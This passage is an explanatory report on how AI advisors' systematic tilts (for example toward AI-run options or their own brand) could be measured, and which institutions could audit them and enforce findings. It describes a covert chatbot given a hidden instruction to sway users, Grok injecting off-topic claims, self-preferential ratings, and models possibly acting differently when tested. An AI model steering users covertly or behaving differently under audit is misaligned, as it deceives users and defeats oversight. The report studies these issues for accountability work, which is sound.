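# Who could audit the lean of AI advisors, and what could make the findings binding

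## What would an audit of AI advice look for, and who could be made to act on it?

An audit of AI advice would test whether an AI system recommends some options more often than the facts and the aims of the person asking justify. The familiar model is financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books against a published standard, and company law sets out what the directors must do if the books are wrong. AI advice has no settled standard. Several bodies could plausibly do the auditing, and it is unclear who would have to act on a bad result.

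An AI advisor is any AI system that a person or organisation uses to get a recommendation about what to do, including an ordinary chatbot when someone asks it "should I?" Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had roughly 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of those, or 6%, people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Careers accounted for 26% of these requests, just behind health and wellness at 27%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

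A lean is a systematic tilt in an advisor's recommendations that the facts of the case and the user's aims do not justify. For example, a school-leaver might ask a chatbot whether to train as a nurse or as a machine-learning engineer. Engineering may well be the right answer if the pay, the job openings and the student's interests support it. The advisor has a lean if it recommends engineering more often than those factors justify across many such students, so a single odd answer is not enough to show one. Researchers have already measured tilts toward AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that merely giving a job an AI-related title raised the salary that models predicted for it by about 10%.

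Organisations face the same problem. The manager of a city benefits office might ask a chatbot whether software or staff should sort incoming applications. Nobody seems to have counted how often managers ask this. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 38% of employed US adults reported using chatbots for tasks at work, but those tasks include much besides advice.

Suppose an auditor tests the benefits-office question with many pairs of equally good options, matched on cost, error rate and waiting time. A coin toss decides which option in each pair is labelled "AI-run" and which "staff-run". Because the labels are random, any small difference in quality that the auditor overlooked evens out over the whole set, and a neutral advisor would pick the AI-run option 50% of the time. Suppose this advisor picks it 60% of the time. With 100 pairs, a neutral advisor would land within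 about ten points of 50% nineteen times in twenty, so 60% would be a borderline result. With 1,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to about three points, and luck would no longer plausibly explain the 60%.

A finding is the auditor's documented conclusion that a named model version leans by a stated amount on a stated test. In this example, the model leans ten points toward the AI-run option. A recurring audit repeats the same test on a schedule and after model changes, so that anyone can compare this spring's 60% with next autumn's figure. A finding is binding if someone must respond to it in a set way or face a penalty.

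### Many users, few advisors

Many human careers teachers have prejudices stronger than a ten-point lean, but their prejudices differ (one pushes medicine, another the building trades), so over a whole country they partly cancel out. Nothing cancels a lean in one widely used advisor. For every thousand people who bring it the hypothetical choice, about a hundred more will hear "AI-run" than would have heard it from a neutral source.

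People consult few models. In the Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 44% of US adults reported using ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini and 6% Claude. Web traffic is even more concentrated. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reported estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that gave ChatGPT 55.7% of October's visits to generative-AI sites, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%. Together that is 91%, although the count leaves out phone apps.

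Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm beats each alternative. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) attributes the result to errors that correlate across the adopters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) raises the concern that an advisor that always recommends what currently looks best leaves few chances to learn how good the alternatives are. For example, if every benefits office follows the same advice to hand its sorting to software, nobody finds out how well the staff would have done.

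Yet Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have, on the whole, overstated their case. People make correlated errors too, since hiring managers in general overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Competition also corrects some of the damage, because a firm can hire good candidates that its rivals missed by relying on a shared algorithm. Their argument concerns hiring, and the point about competition applies poorly to a school-leaver, who has no rivals to outbid and may choose a career only once. Another point, that a bias in one shared system is easier to find and remove than the same bias spread over hundreds of separate ones, applies very well. If three products receive nine in ten web visits, an auditor can cover most of the market by testing those three.

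It is less certain that different models share the same lean. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested tilted toward AI in their salary estimates, but the evidence that models generally give similar answers has been challenged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models converge on the same answers to open-ended questions. It found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still passed the original paper's similarity threshold, simply because both answers responded to the same prompt. It left open whether the convergence is real. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants seemed to standardise programmers' code style in data-science contests, while their approaches to the problem stayed varied. An auditor would therefore have to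 test each advisor separately.

A shared tilt can also be good. Following AI's financial advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend, according to research by Taha Choukhmane reported in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. Such a tilt doesn't count as a lean under the definition above, because the facts support it.

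### How far AI advice moves people

This matters only if people act on what they hear. The largest field test of covert steering suggests the effect can be very small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then split the users at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

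Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom made its argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create openings. When the chatbot did make the argument, it was brief, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat. Users also rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did.

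Advice differs from this set-up because the user raises the subject. A student who asks which career to choose gets a recommendation every time, so advice doesn't face the shortage of openings that weakened the covert campaign. The 1-point result is therefore a poor guide to how much a lean in advice could do. The 21-point result is also a poor guide, because it came from a chatbot instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also tested a chatbot instructed to persuade, this time with people who could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A chat with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a control conversation, and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Even a temporary effect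 could matter for careers or software contracts, where a single decision can commit someone for years.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize would go to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. ChatGPT had no instruction to push them toward giving more or less. People rated it well above the human advisors for rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none.

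The experiment could not show that AI advice is harmless. With roughly 150 people in each group, the margin of error on each average was about £4 either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the two kinds of advisor recommended almost the same thing. When they named a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. Nobody in the experiment met an advisor with a distinct lean, so the results cannot show how such an advisor would affect people's choices.

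Some evidence suggests that people follow AI advice on personal matters. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. About 75% reported following the advice they got in a 20-minute chat about health, careers or relationships when asked two to three weeks later. For careers, the figure was 65%. These figures are self-reported and overstate the AI's influence, since 59.5% of a control group that chatted about hobbies also reported following advice. People also don't accept all advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. A lean backed by good reasons would be harder to resist, and the hypothetical advisor could give good reasons for either option because the two are equally good.

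So a lean could plausibly cause harm, but the size of that harm is unknown. This is a fair reason to measure leans, but a weaker reason to impose heavy penalties.

### Who could run the audit, and what could bind

Four kinds of body could be the institutional home of such an audit, meaning the organisation that runs it and answers for it:

- Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models, and one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, ran the trial by Luettgau and colleagues.
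- Accredited private auditors would be firms whose competence and independence an authority has formally recognised, and which could lose that recognition.
- University researchers can put test questions to the models through the interfaces that developers open to the public, as Trabelsi and colleagues did from Bar-Ilan University in Israel.
- Consumer-protection agencies enforce the law against traders who mislead or mistreat their customers.

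The body that produces a finding need not be the one that makes it binding. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, could make a finding binding on developers, who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply. A developer's own safety framework could also do this. The framework is a published document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. Other possible sources of binding force are US state laws on AI developers and general consumer law, which is much older than the rest.

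### Five tests for any home

Auditors need access to the product people actually use, because testing the bare model may measure the wrong thing. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to their model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries, but in live chats it adapted to the user and suggested £37 on average. The covert campaign that Velez and colleagues ran was entirely in the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation, so an auditor who reached the same model by another route would have found nothing. Memory also complicates an audit. In the UK trial, people whose chatbot had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often, 78% against 74%.

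An auditor needs to be independent of both developers and governments that promote AI. Developers have an obvious interest in the findings, since advice that leans toward AI-run options favors what they sell. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive models could sway public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government's interest is less obvious. A ministry that has promised voters growth from AI may not welcome a finding that chatbots oversell AI, and an institute inside that ministry would have to publish the finding anyway.

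An auditor would need the capacity to repeat the audit, because advisors change without notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments; an audit in April would have missed it. Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could catch such shifts, because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot tells people. But tracking a lean takes more data than spotting one. If a new version of the hypothetical advisor picked the AI-run option 55% of the time instead of 60%, an auditor with 1,000 pairs for each version could only just tell the improvement from chance. The auditor would need staff and money to test every release of each main product.

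An auditor would need the power to compel information, because questioning an advisor from outside can show that it leans but usually not why. The remedy depends on the cause. An operator can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but fixing a habit from training may take a new model. Only the company knows how many people asked the question. Anthropic chose to publish its count of guidance-seeking conversations, but another developer could withhold its own.

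An auditor without the *power to bind* could have the other four strengths and publish the 60% finding without any change following. Some bodies can order a change or impose a fine themselves. Others would have to hand the finding to a regulator, which could act only if it had a rule covering a ten-point lean between two equally good options in a product that has broken no other law.

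## How can an auditor tell a lean from sound advice?

A developer accused of a lean can reply that its advisor recommends AI because AI is often the better choice. Software may sort benefits applications faster than staff can, and a machine-learning engineer may earn more than a nurse. An auditor who only counts how often the advisor recommends AI can't rule out this explanation.

Trabelsi and colleagues faced this problem in the first of their three experiments. They wrote 20 questions about investments, studies, careers and start-ups, worded each one five ways, and asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations each time. AI appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists, usually in first place. It was in about 99% of the study and start-up lists, 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

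The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody has established how often AI should appear in such a list. They also asked for the "top", "best" or "most promising" options at the moment, which made AI a more likely answer. A developer could defend even the 99%, since a list of promising software ideas in 2026 would look odd with no AI in it. To call the pattern a lean, an auditor needs a benchmark, meaning an independent standard for what the advice should have been.

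### Checking estimates against records

Advice often rests on recorded facts, such as what a job pays. In their second experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues used US Labor Department records of jobs for which employers wanted to hire skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs by year, state, industry, occupation and wage level, then had the models estimate each salary from the job's title and basic details. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

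This answers much of the developer's reply. If AI jobs pay more, the records already include the extra pay, and only what the models add beyond that counts against them. The developer's best remaining argument is that the records give the "prevailing wage", an official going rate for an occupation in an area, and employers can pay more. If they pay AI specialists far more, the models could be right about real salaries and still look wrong.

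In the third experiment, which doesn't depend on wages, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a US college programme awarded in a given year, based on the kind of institution and the previous year's number. The researchers compared 304 yearly records from AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the true counts, the estimates for AI programmes were about 28% higher than those for the other programmes. General enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain this, because it would have inflated the estimates for computer science too.

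The degree result is less precise than the salary result, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 46%. The estimate also falls to about 15% among programmes that had a record from the year before. A developer could say that the models mainly misjudge new programmes, and that AI programmes are more often new. The researchers had already partly addressed this by matching programmes without an earlier record to others that also lacked one.

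An auditor can use records like these to check the facts behind a recommendation, but not to answer a "should I?" question, because no record shows which career a person should have chosen.

### Stated trust and actual choices

An auditor can work around the missing records by building a case with a known right answer. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) did this with eight models in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. They showed each model ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and told it to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better predictor in half the trials.

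A model giving sound advice would therefore have chosen the algorithm half the time. The models chose it in about 70% of the trials on student performance and on reoffending. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no choice in the rest. When a second algorithm replaced the human, the models as a group showed no consistent preference.

Asking the models whom they trusted would have suggested the opposite. Across 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music, all eight models gave human experts higher average trust ratings than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. An audit should therefore test recommendations in concrete cases, because a model's stated opinion of AI is a poor guide to what it will recommend.

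A developer would reasonably object that these models were from 2024. In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models. The newer models mostly bet on the better predictor, and their remaining tilt toward algorithms narrowly missed statistical significance. The average gap in trust ratings was now close to zero, but the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. In about 18 months, one result had shrunk and the other had partly changed direction, so a single audit would soon have been out of date.

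### Changing one label

An auditor can also change a single label in a case and see whether the advice changes. Trabelsi and colleagues did this with 495 of their job pairs, giving the models each job's details once under the AI-related title and once under the ordinary one. This test produced the 10.17% rise in estimated salaries, and the title must have caused it because nothing else had changed.

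That alone doesn't make the rise an error, because a job title carries information. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.7% more than their partners. The models estimated a 10.2% premium, so they overstated the AI jobs' relative pay by about 7% (1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073).

Both salary results are stronger evidence of a lean than the 75% figure, because each removes at least some of AI's real advantages from the comparison, while the count of lists removes none. The matched-jobs result compares estimates with recorded pay, and the title swap changes only the job's title. But the 7% excess still relies on the prevailing wage, so the objection about actual pay applies to it too.

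An auditor doesn't need wage records for the hypothetical benefits-office test, because its options are designed to be equally good. A developer might reply that the advisor can still infer something from the label, for instance that the service will run at night or get cheaper. The auditor can rule out those inferences by specifying the opening hours and the price in the question.

A harder objection is that models react to almost any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a model 919 medical exam cases. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of them when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference too small to tell from chance. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the first figure would look like gender bias. The researchers then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity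 to patients' gender and to writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

Yang and colleagues also offer a remedy, which is to paraphrase the same questions, changing about as many words as the label swap does, and count only the amount by which the swap's effect exceeds the paraphrase's. Measuring direction also helps, because random sensitivity to wording should push an advisor toward AI about as often as away from it, while a lean pushes mostly one way. When the researchers applied their method to guessing people's occupations from short biographies, it still detected a clear gender bias.

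The salary swap meets this standard fairly well. The estimates rose by similar amounts in the seven models with downloadable weights (10.5%) and the four closed ones (9.5%), which is hard to explain by random sensitivity. But too few pairs of titles differed only in the word "AI", so the researchers had to swap whole titles, and other words in them may have caused part of the increase.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed the model's own name, a label that carries no information about the options. They told GPT-4o that it was either ChatGPT or Gemini, and asked it to rate a proposal for security software built on either GPT or Gemini, out of seven. When told it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT-based version at 5.74 and the Gemini-based version at 5.62. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.60 and 5.88. The proposals were the same both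 times, so the model's name must have affected the ratings.

The researchers ran 24 such tests on two models, covering job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. In 20 of them, the model significantly favoured the option that matched its assigned name. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point, and both models are now old. The tests also compared one AI company's product with another's, so they provide evidence of self-preference but little evidence of whether a model would favour software over staff.

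### Asking people, or other models

A panel of people could supply the missing standard. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products, each with a description written by either a person or a model. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description nearly nine times in ten. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each description chose it 28% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific papers, at 77% for GPT-4 and 60% for the assistants. The researchers concluded that there was discrimination in the product choices but called the result for papers inconclusive.

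A human panel can show that an advisor departs from human judgement, but not that the human judgement is right. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that models may be better shoppers than people. A developer would also challenge the choice of panel, and Laurito and colleagues used a small group of human assistants. The choice is especially awkward for advice about automation, because careers advisers and benefits staff have their own jobs at stake.

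Comparing models with one another takes less work. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models from the US, China and Europe whether they agreed that AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring at finding top candidates, and whether they agreed with the reverse claim. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour AI, all ten scored between 0.29 and 1.04.

An auditor can miss a lean by testing a claim in only one direction. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.07, close to neutral, on the claim that AI-assisted hiring is better, but 1.00 on the reverse claim, which it mostly rejected.

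Ten models share the preference, so it isn't specific to one company. Their agreement doesn't establish whether the preference is an error, because all ten could be right or could have learned the same mistake from similar training text. Guey and colleagues use the word "bias" only where an outside norm exists, such as employment law on gender and age. They know of no such norm for AI in hiring, so they report a systematic preference instead.

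Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test of eight models on one workplace dilemma, a colleague who may be impaired while doing a high-responsibility job. Mistral's standard model never recommended a formal report, even when patients or air passengers might be in danger, while Gemini moved quickly to formal steps as the danger rose. Conflicting advice on the same facts can't all be best, but the comparison doesn't show which model is wrong, and Mistral could say that the others overreact.

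### The developer's promises and the user's aims

A model specification, a developer's published statement of how its model should behave, offers a different kind of standard. Suppose a specification promises advice that doesn't favor the developer's own line of business. An auditor who found that the model recommended AI 60% of the time when the options were equally good could report a broken promise without deciding how good AI is at sorting applications.

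The developer could hardly reject its own promise as a standard, but it could dispute what the promise means. It might say that the promise describes only a goal, or that "balanced" never meant an even split. It could also rewrite the promise before the next audit. A developer that promises little is also hard to catch this way. A government's definition of neutrality has a similar weakness, since the next government can change it.

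The user's aims are a more direct benchmark, because whether a tilt counts as a lean depends partly on them. Suppose the benefits manager says that applicants must be able to talk to someone who knows their case, and that speed hardly matters. If the advisor recommends the AI-run option anyway, it has ignored the request. An auditor could write many such profiles, some that favour software and some that favour staff, and check whether the recommendations match the profiles.

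A failure here would prove that the advice doesn't serve the person asking. The developer would probably answer that real aims conflict, and that a good advisor sometimes points out what a client has overlooked. Many users also state no aims. The 20 questions behind the 75% figure contained none, which is another reason that figure proves little.

Swapped labels and stated aims seem like the best basis for the main test, because neither requires the auditor to decide how good AI is in general. The auditor can check any numbers the advisor quotes against recorded outcomes.

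### Crises without a right answer

An advisor can also lean on subjects other than AI. It could, for example, recommend force more often than a crisis justifies, though even experts disagree about what is justified. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 76 nuclear crises devised by two scholars of international relations. The five options ranged from no escalation, through conventional threats and attacks, to nuclear threats and nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of recommendations were for nuclear threats or nuclear use. Almost all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's recommendations.

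The spread between 8% and 23% doesn't show which models lean, because the study had neither correct answers nor a panel of experts. The results for different countries are equally ambiguous. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice or differences in nuclear doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias.

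An auditor can test consistency without knowing the right answer. The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

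A label swap works here too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a fictional contest over a resource between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. The researchers scripted nine rounds of rising tension, let the model decide the tenth, and changed only the language. According to the summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The language of the question shouldn't determine the recommendation, whichever recommendation is better.

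The newest of these studies, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), looks at the reasons behind the choice. Chupilkin had 20 models play a national leader deciding whether to start a war. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of "high" or "low" chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. With the plain version of the question, the models' average willingness to go to war was about 21 out of 100. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, and civilian deaths on those of the other three.

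An auditor could use this method to compare an advisor's weights with a client's. If a government says it puts civilian lives first, advice that depends mainly on the odds of winning doesn't fit its aims. The 17 models' weights don't prove that the models were wrong, however, and the models were playing the leader, which isn't quite the same as advising one.

### How many questions an audit needs

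Even with a good benchmark, an auditor has to rule out luck. Take the hypothetical advisor that picks the AI-run option 60% of the time. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and want at least an 80% chance of catching a real effect of the stated size (the power). The number of independent choices needed is then:

n = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 194

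The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the lean. The 0.50 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single choice at rates of 50% and 60%, and the 0.10 is the lean, the difference between those rates. An auditor who promised greater assurance would need more choices.

Tracking the lean from one round to the next takes far more. To detect a fall from 60% to 55%, the auditor needs:

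n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 in each round

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of choices needed. That number doubles again because the auditor is now comparing two uncertain measurements, rather than one with a fixed 50%. With only 1,000 choices per round, the audit would miss a real five-point fall nearly 40% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the choices are independent, but an advisor that picks the AI-run option in one wording of a question will probably pick it in the next. If an auditor uses five wordings of each question and the answers correlate at 0.5, the auditor needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as many responses.

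| What the audit must detect | Independent choices | Responses with five wordings per question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% instead of 50% | 194 | about 580 | about 117 |
| A fall from 60% to 55%, per round | about 1,530 | about 4,590 | about 918 |

The extra responses guard against a freak result from one odd phrase and reduce the number of carefully matched questions needed, from 194 to 117 in the simpler case. But the benefit soon levels off. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of rewordings can make one question more informative than two independent ones.

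Published studies vary in how well they handle this. Trabelsi and colleagues grouped the five wordings of each question when calculating margins of error, and Jensen and colleagues treated each scenario as one unit, however many responses it produced. Guey and colleagues collected 720 responses per model on AI in hiring, but all of them came from one pair of opposed sentences, translated into 12 languages and presented with varying instructions. A developer could fairly say that the result depends on a single claim.

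Recurring audits repeat the same questions, so the peculiarities of each question largely cancel out when one round is compared with the next. If a model's answers to the same question correlate at 0.5 from one version to the next, the 1,530 falls to about 765. But a developer who has seen the questions could train its next model to do well on them.

### From the test to the product

Even a large sample can mismeasure a lean if the model favours whichever option comes first. In the study by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 picked the first product about 75% of the time. They work through a case in which a model picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and favours AI-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. If the auditor shows every pair in both orders, the model picks the AI-written text just 58% of the time overall. Showing both orders prevents the preference for the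 first option from creating a false lean, but that preference can still hide most of a real one.

Fixed options also leave out answers that an advisor might prefer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all their topics, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A benefits manager might likewise do best to have software sort the applications and staff review the refusals, but a test that offers only "AI-run" or "staff-run" can't show whether the advisor would suggest this.

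A model's settings can also change its advice. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the Mistral model that had favoured an informal chat in a dangerous aviation case recommended immediate escalation once the researchers turned on its "thinking" mode. Trabelsi and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum wherever they could. A developer could object that its customers use the product with reasoning on, and answering that would require a second test with reasoning on.

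The largest gap may be between the consumer app and the programming interface, or API, that software uses to send questions to a model. Most researchers use the API because it is fast. Lehr and colleagues first tested GPT-4o in the public web app, where it had to assign either its own name or a rival's to a list of good and bad words. It favoured its own name in 90% of cases against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, the figures were 51% and 53%, no different from chance. When the researchers added a line telling the model that it was ChatGPT, the figures rose to 91% and 94%. The app's hidden instructions probably already contained such a line, and an audit that used only the API would have missed the app's strong bias.

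Auditors can't simply copy the app's set-up. Companies don't publish all of its instructions, and the app may also draw on memories of earlier chats, as *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes for health questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that personalisation gives real users of ChatGPT and Gemini different answers from those the bare models give to the same prompts.

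At one minute per response, collecting the table's 4,590 responses by hand in the app would take about 77 hours for each product and round. A sensible compromise is to run the full test through the API and a smaller one through the app. With about 385 independent choices from each, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the app's rate were 60% and the API's 50%. The app test would take about six and a half hours.

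Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an audit should look as much like ordinary use as possible.

Finally, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that a model may be updated without notice, and under the same name, while the auditor is still working. Chupilkin stored the time, the model identifier and the provider with every response, which at least documents what the test measured. An auditor could also repeat a small set of questions every few days, since a sudden change in the answers would reveal an update. Without such records, a developer can respond to any finding by saying that it describes a model nobody uses any more.

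## Could government AI safety institutes run the audits?

Government AI safety institutes mostly test models for dangers such as helping hackers. But the UK and US institutes could each run the benefits-office test within weeks, because it needs only a good set of matched questions and publicly available products. The harder problems are that a minister may not want the result published and no developer is legally required to respond to it.

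### Research bodies without powers

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department. Its directors deal with the most senior people in government. For example, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November.

Its US counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and has been renamed twice. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) linked the change to the administration's move away from safety and toward rapid growth. By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

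The US centre is small and has been losing staff. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre also isn't established in law. Lutnick created it, and Congress would have to pass a bill to make it permanent (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). It can't order a developer to hand over a model, a system prompt or usage figures, so its access depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release.

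In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). A month later the government still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework lets developers veto publication of their models' results.

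The UK institute relies on cooperation too, unlike the European AI Office, which is a regulator with its own powers. This could change, because in October 2026 the UK government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But a cyber security law may be a poor fit for auditing careers advice.

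The institutes' weak powers matter less for auditing lean than for most of their other work. An auditor can test ChatGPT's advice through an ordinary account, and needs OpenAI's help only to learn why the advice leans and how many people received it.

### Scoring models on Chinese state narratives

The US centre has already run something close to a lean audit on political claims. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but one part of the evaluation measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that the centre considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

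The underlying rates are less dramatic than the ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones.

That November the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with on a fixed set of questions. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. An audit in English alone would have missed most of the effect, which is a good reason to test careers and automation advice in several languages too.

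The centre had enlarged its question set since September, so NIST warns against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones. A change like that in a recurring audit would make it impossible to tell whether an advisor had improved. The centre partly solved this by running the new questions on two older DeepSeek models, one of which, R1-0528, scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese. The auditor of a closed product might not be able to do this, because the developer can withdraw the old version.

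The benchmark is a bigger weakness. A US agency decided which of a rival government's claims were misleading, and the score measures only agreement with the rival government. An American model could repeat the US government's talking points and still score zero. The benefits-office test avoids this problem because its options are equally good by design, so no official has to decide what is true.

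Secretary Lutnick's presentation of the DeepSeek results suggests that a government might use audits to promote its own companies. The NIST announcement quotes him as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A government that uses audits this way also has a reason to keep quiet about results that embarrass those companies.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the centre's other tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI. That task would not cover a tilt toward AI in ChatGPT's careers advice, which is not foreign influence. Federal purchasing rules do call for neutrality, but only in models the government buys.

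### Measuring how far AI can move opinion

The UK institute's closest work is on influence on people. Five of the eight researchers behind the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues work there, some jointly with the University of Oxford. Besides the charity experiment, the team ran three experiments on political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

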